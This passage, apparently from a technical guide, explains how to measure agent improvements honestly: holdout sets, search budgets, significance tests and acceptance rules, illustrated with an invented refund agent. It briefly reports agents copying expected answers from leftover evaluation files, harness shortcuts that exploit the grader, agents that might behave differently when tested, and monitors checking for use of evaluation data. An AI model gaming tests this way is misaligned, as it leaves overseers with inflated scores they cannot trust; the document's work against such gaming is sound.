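Eimer and colleagues recommend splitting every source of randomness in an agent test between tuning and testing. They list variations of the environment, its random events, its starting states, the agent's own choices and the random choices of the tuning tool. For the refund agent, that means reserving seeds for the generated orders and the simulated customers' replies, and perhaps repeating the whole search. Reserving a seed for the model itself may be impossible because, as Farmer notes, seeds do not make a hosted model's responses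 repeatable. Each run of such a model is a new random sample anyway, so the developer only has to make sure that the reported score comes from new runs, not from the runs used to select the agent.

### New scenarios and new families

In some tests, a program generates the scenarios, so a new seed produces a new scenario. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends training agents on 500 generated levels of each game and testing them on unseen levels. Its baseline agents overfitted heavily in most games. In some other games, the gap between scores on seen and unseen levels was small only because the agents did badly on both. A small gap between selection and holdout scores is therefore a good sign only if the holdout score has improved.

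How well a gain carries over depends on how much the scenarios have in common. Eggensperger and colleagues compared many settings of their solvers on training problems and on separate test problems. For a set of puzzles about placing rooks on a chessboard, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.99. For a mixed set of industrial problems, they followed an earlier study in using the hardest problems for testing. There the correlation among tuned settings was only 0.15, and the tuning gains did not carry over. Even for a set of problems that all came from one family, the correlation among the best fifth of settings was fairly low, at 0.42. Scenarios that share a template may therefore not respond to the same improvements.

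The industrial example also shows why the refund developer should draw the reserved families at random instead of picking the hardest. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes a compromise between the two methods. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, searched for a better harness on a benchmark of legal work with 1,251 public tasks. Its software chose 100 test tasks to match the benchmark's mix of practice areas, types of work and file types, and to include some of the most demanding tasks, such as the one with the most text to read. The search used 24 other tasks, one from each practice area. On those 24, the share of grading criteria the agent met rose 20.2 points, from 63.1% to 83.3%. On the test tasks it rose 16.7 points, from 63.4% to 80.1%, so the search tasks overstated the gain by 3.5 points.

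A developer can go further and reserve entire benchmarks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests successive versions of a research agent on several benchmarks that were not used to select them, including ones for machine learning engineering and weather forecasting. Within each comparison, every version ran under the same limits on cost or steps, and a run that ended early was scored on the best solution it had found by then. The refund developer should set similar rules when reserving the scenarios. Otherwise someone could wait to see the results before deciding whether a crashed run counts as a failure, and choose the answer that favours the new version.

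### How many scenarios to reserve

The holdout must be large enough to detect the gain the developer hopes for. For a small true gain, the variance formula in the previous section gives a standard error of about √(q/n), where q is the share of the n scenarios on which the starting and final versions disagree. With the refund agent's 200 holdout scenarios and the same 20% disagreement, the standard error is about √(0.20/200), or 3.2 percentage points.

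The usual planning target is an 80% chance of detecting a real gain with a two-sided test at the 5% level. This requires a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. The refund holdout could therefore detect a gain of about 9 points or more. Under the same assumptions, a holdout of 34 tasks run once each, as in Wang and colleagues' harness study, could detect a gain of about 21 points or more.

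These figures treat the scenarios as independent, but those in one family may pass or fail together. If each family has m scenarios, and the changes in result within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured gain grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With ten scenarios per family and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 200 scenarios contain only as much information as 105 unrelated ones. The standard error rises to 4.4 points and the detectable gain to about 12.

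The same invented assumptions give these results for other designs:

| Holdout | Scenarios | Standard error (points) | Detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated scenarios | 200 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 families of 10 | 200 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| 40 families of 5 | 200 | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| 20 families of 50 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| 40 families of 10 | 400 | 3.1 | 8.6 |

Adding scenarios to the same 20 families soon stops helping much. Five times as many scenarios reduce the smallest detectable gain from 12.2 points to 9.6, and no number of them could bring it below 8.9. Doubling the number of families lowers it more, with far fewer scenarios. But inventing new families is harder than filling in a template again.

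A 12-point gain would be large for an agent that already passes 70% of its scenarios. If the final version is five points better, this holdout will give a significant result only about one time in five. Detecting a five-point gain reliably would take about 1,200 scenarios in families of ten. The developer should therefore report an interval, here about 8.5 points either side of the measured gain, and should not treat a non-significant result as evidence that nothing improved. The developer can estimate the disagreement and the correlation from past versions of the agent before the search begins.

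Running each holdout scenario several times also helps, but it reduces only the error from variation in the agent's behaviour. If half of the 20% disagreement comes from this variation and the scenarios are unrelated, three runs per scenario would reduce the standard error from 3.2 to 2.6 points, and no number of runs could reduce it below 2.2. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend repeated runs with different seeds when test problems are scarce.

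Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often using too few runs leads to a wrong ranking of algorithms. They ran four learning algorithms 250 times with every hyperparameter setting to establish the right ranking, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. On Acrobot, the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly 47% of the time with three runs, 22% with 30 and 1% with 100. To save computing time, their method uses a small number of runs to choose a setting, then re-evaluates only that setting with many more.

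A holdout can be large because it is run far less often than the selection set. The refund plan allows 2,000 candidate runs on the selection set, while scoring the starting and final versions once on all 200 holdout scenarios takes 400. Hugging Face paid about $120 to $160 to run its 100 test tasks once, and a similar amount each time it scored a candidate three times on the 24 search tasks. Its search scored 22 candidates, so nearly all the spending was on the smaller set. The main drawback of a holdout is that the developer can't learn from the scenarios in it.

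### Small suites

Many suites are too small to split usefully. Wahi's ten suites had between 9 and 100 cases. Wahi split the largest, a set of contracts to edit, into 81 cases for tuning and 19 held-out cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases, and Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence.

The matching figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A rise of 10.5 points among 19 cases is a net gain of two cases. With 20% disagreement, its standard error would be about 10 points, so the result is compatible with both a full carryover of the gain and no gain.

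The other suites' holdouts contained four to eight cases, each worth 12 to 25 points. Wahi uses these holdouts only to notice gross failures. In suites of fewer than 20 cases, Wahi reserves no cases and relies on fixed checks of each edit and on a language model that judges whether the edit would apply beyond the known cases.

A developer with few scenarios will probably gain more from adding new ones than from carefully splitting the existing ones. If the refund suite had only 30 scenarios, the developer could use all of them for tuning and arrange in advance for the fraud team to write 100 more while the search runs. Nobody could tune the agent on scenarios that had not been written yet. The fraud team should not see the agent's results, because it might then write scenarios that the new version happens to handle well.

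### Sealing the holdout

A holdout scenario that closely resembles one in the selection set mostly tests whether the agent remembers it. The refund developer should therefore look for near-duplicates before splitting the suite and keep each group on the same side of the split. A developer could adapt Wahi's rule for prompt edits, which rejects added text that shares about ten or more consecutive words with a tuning case or contains an identifier found in only one case. Matching words will not catch a paraphrase, which is another reason to reserve whole families.

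The proposer should have no means of reading the holdout. Hugging Face instructed its proposer never to read the test tasks, and its software rejected any iteration in which the proposer had done so. That check catches a breach only after it has happened. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the operating system kept the held-out data out of the proposers' reach. Wahi achieves much the same by giving the models that diagnose failures and write edits no tools, and showing them only tuning cases.

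The agent under test also needs limits on what it can read. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents could open files left over from previous evaluations, where they found the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in one suite. With the old files gone and no tools available, an agent with the same instructions passed 68.1%. The refund developer faces a similar risk, because measuring the starting pass rate of 70% meant running all 400 scenarios, including the 200 reserved ones. The transcripts and individual results for those 200 have to be stored where neither the agent nor the proposer can reach them.

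Eggensperger and colleagues would avoid that first run, since they advise against evaluating anything on the test problems in advance. Wahi runs the starting version on every case to give the tuning and holdout parts the same pass rate. This seems harmless if nobody sees the results for individual holdout cases, and in a small suite it prevents one part from being much harder than the other.

For further protection, someone outside the tuning team can keep the scenarios, run the versions the team submits and return only the totals. In Chen and colleagues' study, a separate evaluation program did this work, so the agents could submit a trained model without seeing the test questions. A custodian can also refuse extra requests for scores, because granting them would gradually turn the holdout into a second selection set.

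### What a sealed holdout cannot detect

Sealing the holdout cannot help when it shares an error with the selection set. One of the programs that prepared Wahi's cases turned reviewers' comments into labels, and it marked a clause as compliant whenever it failed to find a particular phrase. As a result, the agent was marked wrong when it correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses. The tuning loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The deletion would also have raised the agent's score on a holdout labeled by the same program.

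The testing procedure can also have flaws. *Bad Genius* (2026) uses OfficeQA Full, a set of document-based questions, to examine shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. Reserved tasks have different questions but the same procedure, so a harness that exploits a regularity in the procedure keeps its advantage on them. The refund agent's made-up reference number is one such shortcut.

It can be hard to tell whether such a gain is real. The largest single improvement in Hugging Face's search, from 72.8% to 79.2% on the search tasks, came from code that puts finished documents where the grader looks for them. The test tasks have the same rule about where to save files, so the code helps there too. It would also help a law firm with a similar rule, but much less at a firm whose lawyers read whatever the agent produces, wherever it saves the file.

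A sealed holdout would also fail to detect an agent that behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Suppose every order in the refund suite has a round-number price, and the agent checks receipts carefully only when it sees one. The reserved scenarios would have round prices too, so the agent would check carefully there as well, and its scores on both the search and reserved scenarios would be too high. Real requests, or scenarios that another team built with its own tools, are less likely to share this pattern.

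Tests may also leave out the situation in which an agent misbehaves. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted scope. Reserving more of the old tests would not have helped, because none of them covered such a case adequately.

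### Anthropic's study of automated researchers

Tests that differ in format and scoring offer some protection against shared flaws. Chen and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used several such tests. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small language models to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

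For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks with different sources and formats. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, used three kinds of attack. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of its improvements, which is zero if any benchmark score fails to improve, so a method could not score well by improving on only one. This variety appears to have mattered, because when Chen and colleagues let a search work on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

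For each failure, the researchers reserved one more benchmark and never mentioned it to the agents. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the search benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the reserved one. Blocking access to the local data could not fully guarantee that the reserved benchmarks stayed unseen, because the agents could search the web and many safety benchmarks are public. A monitoring model therefore read each method's code and was supposed to reject any method that used evaluation data, including data from the reserved benchmark.

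Chen and colleagues used the reserved benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it became a selection set for everything that followed. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained model on almost every failure in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations of several turns to provoke misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues regard Petri as the actual test because they did not use its scores to choose the methods.

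These results are good evidence that the fixes were not tied to particular benchmarks. They are weaker evidence of how large the improvement is, because a method can lose much of the gain it showed during the search and still beat an untrained model. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues caution that the automated result is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 methods, and that the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas.

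In a further experiment, the agents spent a week improving two models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, this time using Petri scores as the target. Petri could not serve as an independent test of those models, because the agents had already optimized for its scores.

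## Fixing the search budget

A winning score is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries produced it. Chen and colleagues' study, with its roughly 150 methods, is one example. A search budget fixes the number of tries before tuning starts. The refund plan allows 20 candidates and 2,000 candidate runs, but a developer can stay within both limits and still search much more than the plan suggests.

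### What the budget has to count

Anything that gives a lucky score another chance to win, or gives the proposer another look at the selection set, is part of the search. The refund developer could write these limits into the plan:

| Item | Limit (invented) | Extra search if nobody counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 20, with every setting counted separately | One prompt tried at five settings passes for one candidate |
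| Scenario runs | 2,000, one per candidate and scenario | Rerunning failures and keeping the passes |
| Compute | A fixed number of tokens for proposer and agent | A proposer that studies far more material per candidate |
| Score readings | 20 decisions to accept or reject | Edits that respond to partial or per-scenario scores |
| Human interventions | Repairs to broken code, each logged | An engineer who tests drafts before the log starts |
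| Restarts | Only after technical failures, before anyone reads a score | Several searches, of which only the best appears in the report |
| Search space | Prompts and tool descriptions | New kinds of change once the first kind has failed |

Reruns can distort the score the most. Suppose the refund agent had a 70% chance of passing each scenario on every run. If the developer reran each failure once and kept the better result, the expected score would be 1 − 0.3², or 91%, without any change to the agent. The plan should specify in advance how to combine repeated runs, for example by averaging them.

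Score readings matter because each one gives the proposer information about the selection scenarios. The counting formula behind Bertran and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much. If the proposer learns only whether each of 20 candidates replaced the incumbent, there are at most 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sequences of answers. With 100 independent scenarios and 95% confidence, the formula limits the gap between the final version's selection score and its true score to 30 points. If the proposer reads the scores, each of which can take 101 values, the limit is 69 points. Both limits are loose, but they show how much more room 20 scores give the proposer to adapt to the scenarios than 20 decisions do.

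People also do some of the selecting in a search. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. A count of the rules EURISKO tried would not include that work. In the refund search, an engineer who reads four drafts and submits the most promising one does not inflate the score through luck, but does give the method an advantage over a rival without such an engineer. If the engineer first runs the drafts on the selection scenarios, all four count as candidates.

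Restarting a search is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the score. Hu and Tang restarted all their GEPA runs twice, once because a limit on open files made model calls fail and once because the proposer's context window was too small for the longer instructions. They fixed both faults before analysing any GEPA result and did not analyse the earlier outputs. Their own loops also replaced invalid and duplicate instructions with fresh ones, which takes extra compute but does not select for high scores. But a developer who runs the refund search five times on the same scenarios and reports the best result has tried 100 candidates, not 20.

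Two searches can test the same number of candidates but use very different amounts of compute, which makes compute easy to overlook. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave its own method and its rivals the same number of harness evaluations, since these were the main bottleneck. But its proposer can read the code, scores and transcripts of every earlier candidate. The paper estimates that one evaluation in its largest setting yields up to 10 million tokens of material, compared with at most 26,000 for six earlier methods. When the proposer had only code and scores, without transcripts, the best accuracy on a text classification task fell from 56.7% to 41.3%. A budget stated in evaluations would not reveal this advantage. The advantage is real and not a sign of overfitting, since the proposer never saw test results and the final harness scored 48.6% on the test sets, against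 40.9% for the best earlier one.

The search space can change the error even when the number of candidates stays the same. The refund figure of 5.9 points for 20 equal candidates applies when each candidate disagrees with the incumbent on 20% of the scenarios. If the developer also lets the proposer rewrite the control code, and disagreement rises to 40%, the expected overstatement rises to 8.4 points.

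### What a cap on candidates buys

Under the original assumptions, with 100 selection scenarios, the measured gain of the best of 5 equally good candidates is too high by about 3.7 points on average. The error is 5.9 points for the best of 20 and 7.9 for the best of 100, so testing 20 times as many candidates roughly doubles it. Using 400 scenarios would halve these errors to 1.8, 3.0 and 4.0 points. A search with 100 candidates on 400 scenarios therefore has about the same expected error as one with 5 candidates on 100 scenarios, but it needs 40,000 runs instead of 500.

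A cap on the number of candidates does little to reduce score inflation, but it makes the inflation easier to predict. Knowing the number in advance, the developer can estimate how large a lead luck alone would produce, and can treat a measured gain of six points from 20 candidates with suspicion. The cap also prevents the developer from searching until a lucky score turns up, and it limits both the cost of the search and how far it can move from ordinary agents.

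The winner's score is still biased under a fixed search budget, because the best of just five worthless candidates will appear to gain 3.7 points. A fixed budget also doesn't protect against exploits such as the made-up reference number, which a single candidate can discover. A tight cap may also end the search before the proposer has found a real improvement.

### More candidates or more scenarios

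With a fixed number of runs, every extra candidate leaves fewer scenarios for the others. Suppose the refund candidates do differ in quality, with a standard deviation of three points, and that the average candidate is as good as the incumbent. Hu and Tang's model, with the other invented assumptions unchanged, gives these averages for a single round of 2,000 runs:

| Candidates | Scenarios per candidate | Winner's real gain (points) | Overstatement (points) |
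|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 200 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 40 | 3.5 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.9 | 16.3 |

The real gain barely changes between 10 and 50 candidates, while the overstatement more than quadruples. Testing more candidates raises the chance that a good one is among them, but each one gets a shorter test, which makes a good one harder to recognise. The best split depends on how much the candidates differ. Of these five options, 100 candidates would give the largest real gain if the true spread were ten points, but five or ten would do best if it were one point.

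Hu and Tang found a similar pattern when they gave GEPA the same number of scoring calls with validation sets of different sizes. After 1,000 calls, the gains in percentage points were:

| Validation items | TREC, measured | TREC, held-out | Banking77, measured | Banking77, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

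The size of the validation set greatly affected the measured gain but barely affected the held-out gain. With 256 items, GEPA had found only three candidates by this point, so a longer search might have favoured the larger set. The earlier figures show that it did not at 2,250 calls. It did not at 4,000 calls either, where Hu and Tang had complete runs with 64 and 256 items. Held-out gains on TREC and Banking77 were 21.6 and 2.9 points with 64 items, and 18.1 and 0.5 points with 256. The smaller set still overstated the gain by more, at 7.2 points on TREC and 10.5 on Banking77, compared with 1.4 and 4.6 for the larger set.

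GEPA's runs with 16 items seem to have found better instructions than they returned. On TREC after 1,000 calls, the returned instruction scored 4.9 points lower on held-out items than the best candidate Hu and Tang scored on them. Some of that difference is due to chance variation in the held-out scores, and Hu and Tang scored only about a quarter of the candidates. With 256 items the difference was 0.2 points, but there were few candidates to choose from.

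The comparison allowed the same number of scoring calls for each set size, but the proposer did more work with the smaller set. Within 1,000 scoring calls, GEPA used its larger model, the proposer, to analyse failures 38 to 45 times per run with 16 items and only three to five times with 256. The small set's good results therefore required about ten times as much work from the more expensive model. A developer who spends mainly on the proposer might prefer the larger set.

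For MIPROv2, Hu and Tang fixed the number of trials at 24, so each search with 256 items used 6,144 validation runs and each search with 16 items used 384. The larger set raised the held-out gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. In three of the ten searches with the small set, six to nine instructions tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the unchanged starting instruction. More scenarios helped when the number of candidates stayed the same. In the GEPA runs, using more scenarios meant testing fewer candidates, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

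Tuning in reinforcement learning involves the same choice between trying more settings and testing each one more often. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, allowed each search to train at most 100 agents, then retrained the agent with the chosen setting 20 times, using different seeds. When they tuned an agent that balances a pole on a cart, random search reached an average reward of 139.1 with one run per setting, 123.0 with three and 105.7 with five. On a harder task, swinging up a pendulum, five runs per setting did much worse than one when the search could train only 25 agents, but slightly better when it could train 100.

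Hertel and colleagues got the best results from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to choose the next setting. The best version allowed for noise in the scores and reached 158.3 on the cart task without repeating settings. Stopping weak settings early also lets a search try more settings, but this method reached only 134.4, below plain random search.

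Their searches covered wide ranges of settings, many of which probably trained very poor agents, so a single run was often enough to reject a setting. Small edits to a refund agent that already works are likely to produce scores only a few points apart, so its developer has more reason to use the budget on scenarios, particularly if the selection score will influence any decision before the holdout is opened.

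### Comparing methods on equal budgets

A method that gets more attempts than other methods may look better even if it makes worse use of each one. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies of harness evolution unfairly compared the evolved agent with an original agent that had far fewer attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they gave every method five attempts per task.

In parallel sampling, the unchanged agent makes five independent attempts. In sequential refinement, it sees a summary of its last attempt before making the next. Harness evolution revises one harness for the whole suite between attempts, and harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without test cases, the method had to choose one answer by itself. With test cases, a task counted as solved if any of the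 five attempts passed.

| Method | Without test cases | With test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Repeated attempts can account for harness evolution's whole gain over the original agent. Harness evolution reached 79.0%, which is 11.4 points above the original agent's single attempt, but the unchanged agent reached 82.0% with five attempts. Harness evolution also used models to diagnose failures and edit the harness, so counting only attempts understates the computation it used.

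Two methods that use the same number of attempts during the search can need different numbers afterwards. A developer can reuse an evolved harness on new tasks with one attempt each, whereas parallel sampling needs five attempts on every task and some way to choose among them. The refund agent has no test case that shows which of five replies to a real customer is right, so the results without test cases are more relevant to it. In those results too, harness evolution did worse than parallel sampling, by about five points. The case for evolving a harness once and reusing it also depends on the gain carrying over to new tasks, and in Wang and colleagues' held-out test the average gain was zero.

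Long games gave the opposite result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing, and its score measures how efficiently the agent completes each level compared with people. With a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 on the 25 public games when it refined its play with a fixed harness, and 77.5 when it could also revise the harness. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Revising only the agent's memory gave scores of 59.3 and 25.9 respectively, so the new tools and skills the agents wrote for themselves accounted for much of the gain.

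A cap on actions does not necessarily limit how much a model thinks or writes between them, but a time limit does. Wang and colleagues used a time limit in their other test, which gave each method 12 hours on five games from a benchmark called EdgeBench. Revising the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. These gains were smaller than in the test with capped actions, possibly because of the different budget, but the games and starting harnesses also differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that revising the harness helps in games because they are hard, unfamiliar and rich in feedback. Equal budgets therefore do not always favour the simpler method. They show whether revising the harness achieved more than the same number of attempts or hours would have without it.

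### Performance as a function of the budget

One comparison at one budget can still mislead, because the better method at five tries may be the worse one at fifty. Dodge and colleagues, in *Show Your Work* (2019), propose reporting the expected best score for each possible number of tries. If V is the score of a randomly drawn candidate, the expected best of n draws is

E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

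where the sum runs over the scores v seen in the search, and P is the share of tried candidates with such a score. The first term in the brackets is the chance that all n draws score at most v. Subtracting the chance that all of them score below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose the refund developer tries five small prompt edits, which score 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74%, and five complete rewrites, which score 50, 60, 68, 74 and 78%. These scores are invented. For two draws, the best edit scores 74% with probability 1 − (4/5)², or 36%. The formula weights the other scores in the same way.

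| Number of tries | Expected best edit (%) | Expected best rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 76.1 |

Rewrites would look better than edits, by 78% to 74%, if a report gave only the best of five. But the table shows that edits are the better choice for a developer who can make only one or two tries. The formula draws only from the observed scores and can draw the same one twice, so its estimates are too low near the full budget. It gives 76.1% for five rewrites, although the best of the five scored 78%.

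The formula assumes independent draws, as in random search. If the proposer learns from earlier candidates, this assumption fails, and the developer would have to repeat the whole search several times and average the best score at each budget. The winner's curse also inflates curves based on selection scores. If 20 refund candidates all had a true pass rate of 70%, the curve would still climb to about 76%. Hu and Tang avoided this by working out from the logs which instruction GEPA would have returned after a given number of calls, then reporting that instruction's held-out score. They also cite SIREN, a method for reporting results after a budgeted search, which evaluates the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying.

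### How AlgoPerf limits tuning

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for algorithms that train neural networks, applies several of these rules. A competitor submits a training algorithm, and the organisers measure how quickly it reaches a target score on a set of training tasks called workloads. Each workload fixes the data, model, target and time limit. Almost any training algorithm can look good after enough tuning of its hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training starts. The organisers therefore count tuning as part of the algorithm.

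MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes two sets of rules with separate leaderboards. Under external tuning, a submission may try a fixed number of hyperparameter settings in parallel, and training stops when one of them reaches the target. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must do any workload-specific tuning within the training time of a single run. Under both, competitors may not change the workloads or add settings for individual workloads. The organisers run every submission themselves on identical hardware, and the published times are medians of five repetitions.

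The round on that page had eight workloads. The more recent *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) uses nine, including a new language-modelling task, and gives self-tuning submissions 1.5 times the base time limit. For the shortest workload, which reconstructs MRI images, this raises the limit from 2,745 seconds to about 4,118.

Under external tuning, the range of settings a submission may draw from matters as much as the number of tries. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, found that successful algorithms need a search space suited to the tuning budget. Suppose an algorithm works well in a tenth of its search space. Five random settings then have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including a good one, and twenty have an 88% chance. Halving the space without losing any of the good part raises the chance for five settings to 67%.

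The competition also discouraged algorithms that fit only the published workloads. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), held-out variants of the workloads added nothing to the score directly, but a submission that failed to train a variant quickly enough lost its score on the matching published workload. The refund developer could adopt a similar rule and report no gain unless the final version does at least as well as the starting version on the reserved families. With only 200 holdout scenarios, however, this rule would reject a version with no true change about half the time, so it would need to allow a drop that chance could explain.

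### Whether a budget can be gamed

AlgoPerf's search spaces also show how someone could get around a search budget. A competitor could spend months tuning on the published workloads, find the tenth of the space that works, and submit only that part. All five official tries would then succeed, and the budget would not count the earlier tuning. The refund developer could do the same by testing 80 versions on the selection scenarios before writing a plan that allows 20. If the developer then picks the best of all 100 versions, the expected overstatement is 7.9 points, rather than the 5.9 expected for 20.

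Requiring one set of rules for all workloads makes this harder, because earlier tuning has to produce something that works on every workload. Knowledge that general is close to what the benchmark is meant to reward. Held-out variants add a further check in rounds that use them, because competitors cannot tune on an unknown workload. But MLCommons lets teams enter several submissions if the submissions are sufficiently different, which gives those teams more tries than the tuning rules alone would.

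The budget only needs to cover versions that anyone has scored on the current selection scenarios, including versions from before the plan existed. Nobody can count all earlier tuning, and most of it does no harm. Experience with other refund agents, for example, may give the developer better ideas, and the resulting gains are real. If the number of versions already scored is unknown, the developer can write a new selection set and start counting from zero.

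A developer who builds a harness around a model and tests it on a public benchmark may be unable to find out how much the model was tuned for that benchmark. For example, Wang and colleagues mention that current models may already have been optimised for Terminal-Bench during training. Private scenarios avoid this problem if the model's developer has never had access to them.

Dishonest accounting mainly damages comparisons between methods and estimates of how much search a result required. It also makes the winner's selection score less trustworthy. It does not bias a score on an untouched holdout, because nobody could tune the 80 hidden versions to scenarios they were never run on. A plan cannot prove that there were no hidden trials, so readers also have to check the search record and who had access to the scenarios.

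## Deciding whether a measured improvement should be kept

The developer has to decide whether each of the 20 candidates in the refund plan should replace the incumbent. The usual rule, greedy acceptance, keeps whichever version scores higher, but identical versions can get different scores. In *Cortex* (2026), a study of skills and rules for coding agents, two measurements of the same unchanged harness differed by 3.3 points.

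Greedy acceptance keeps out many bad changes. *Scale and Selection* (2026) compares it with accepting every revision, using robot agents that work through a visual interface. Accepting everything made the agent worse within ten rounds, whereas greedy acceptance improved its score over thirty. In three greedy searches, which scored candidates on 5, 10 and 20 tasks, success on those tasks rose from 20% to 40%, 30% to 70% and 40% to 55%, respectively. Most of this improvement did not carry over to held-out tasks, where the final versions succeeded 47%, 54% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the original harness.

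### Counting wins and losses

Running both versions on the same scenarios makes the comparison fairer. If two versions with a true pass rate of 70% each ran on a different set of 100 scenarios, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 6.5 points. If they ran on the same 100 scenarios and got different results on 20% of them, the standard error would be 4.5 points, because neither version could benefit from an easier set.

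Only the scenarios on which the two versions get different results matter. A scenario is a win if the candidate passes and the incumbent fails, and a loss if the reverse is true. If the candidate is no better, a win is no more likely than a loss, so the results should look like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test calculates the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well as the candidate. For the nine wins and five losses in the first section's example, that probability is 21%, so the four-point lead is weak evidence. To pass at the 5% level with 14 differing scenarios, the candidate would need 11 wins and 3 losses. With 20 differing scenarios, it would need 15 wins and 5 losses, a lead of ten points.

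The test assumes independent tosses, but an edit that happens to suit one template could produce five wins at once. The refund developer can allow for this by counting each family once, as a win if the candidate passes more of its scenarios than the incumbent does. This leaves at most 20 tosses, one for each family in the selection set.

Counting wins and losses also reveals damage that an average hides. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer give each loss more weight than a win and limit the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break. If losses count double, nine wins and five losses come to −1, and the rule rejects the candidate. Rejection may suit the retailer if the five losses are frauds that the incumbent was catching.

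### Allowing for many candidates

The 5% level in McNemar's test applies to a single candidate chosen without looking at the scores. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 refund candidates would have to pass at 0.25%. The chance of even one false promotion then stays below 5%, provided the selection scores have not influenced what the proposer writes. With 20 differing scenarios, a candidate would need 17 wins and 3 losses. Shawn objects that an open-ended run cannot know the number of tests in advance, and that the correction is so strict that it misses real gains. Setting a search budget fixes the number of tests in advance but does not address the missed gains.

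Select-then-confirm splits the selection set in half. The developer picks the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other. If the second half is fresh, the candidate's score there is free of the winner's curse, but the check is weak when the set is small. With 50 confirming scenarios and 20% disagreement, the candidate and incumbent would get different results on about ten scenarios, and a candidate only as good as the incumbent would win most of those ten about 38% of the time.

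*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits itself overnight and used this kind of check successfully. On the fourth night, the agent completed more tasks in its own tests, though the gain never exceeded two standard errors. The gain did not appear on reserved tasks, and the agent withdrew the edit. On most nights, the agent kept no edit.

*Prompt2Skill* (2026) uses a fresh batch of tasks in every round, so that an edit is not tested on the same tasks that led to it. Its threshold for keeping an edit is looser than the usual 5% standard, and it does not adjust for the number of candidates or rounds.

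### A threshold based on what edits usually do

A significance test guards against false promotions, but a developer may care more about the expected quality of the agent. Hu and Tang derive the rule that maximises expected improvement in a single round. Let μ be the average true effect of the proposer's edits, s the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard error of a measured gain. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is

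μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (measured gain − μ),

which is positive when

measured gain > −μ × e²/s².

Suppose the average refund edit makes the agent two points worse, and s is three points. With 100 scenarios and 20% disagreement, e² is 20, so the threshold is 2 × 20/9, or 4.4 points. With 400 scenarios, it falls to 1.1 points. If the average edit did no harm, the threshold would be zero and greedy acceptance would be the best rule. Even a one-scenario lead would then be worth accepting on average, although it is far from statistically significant.

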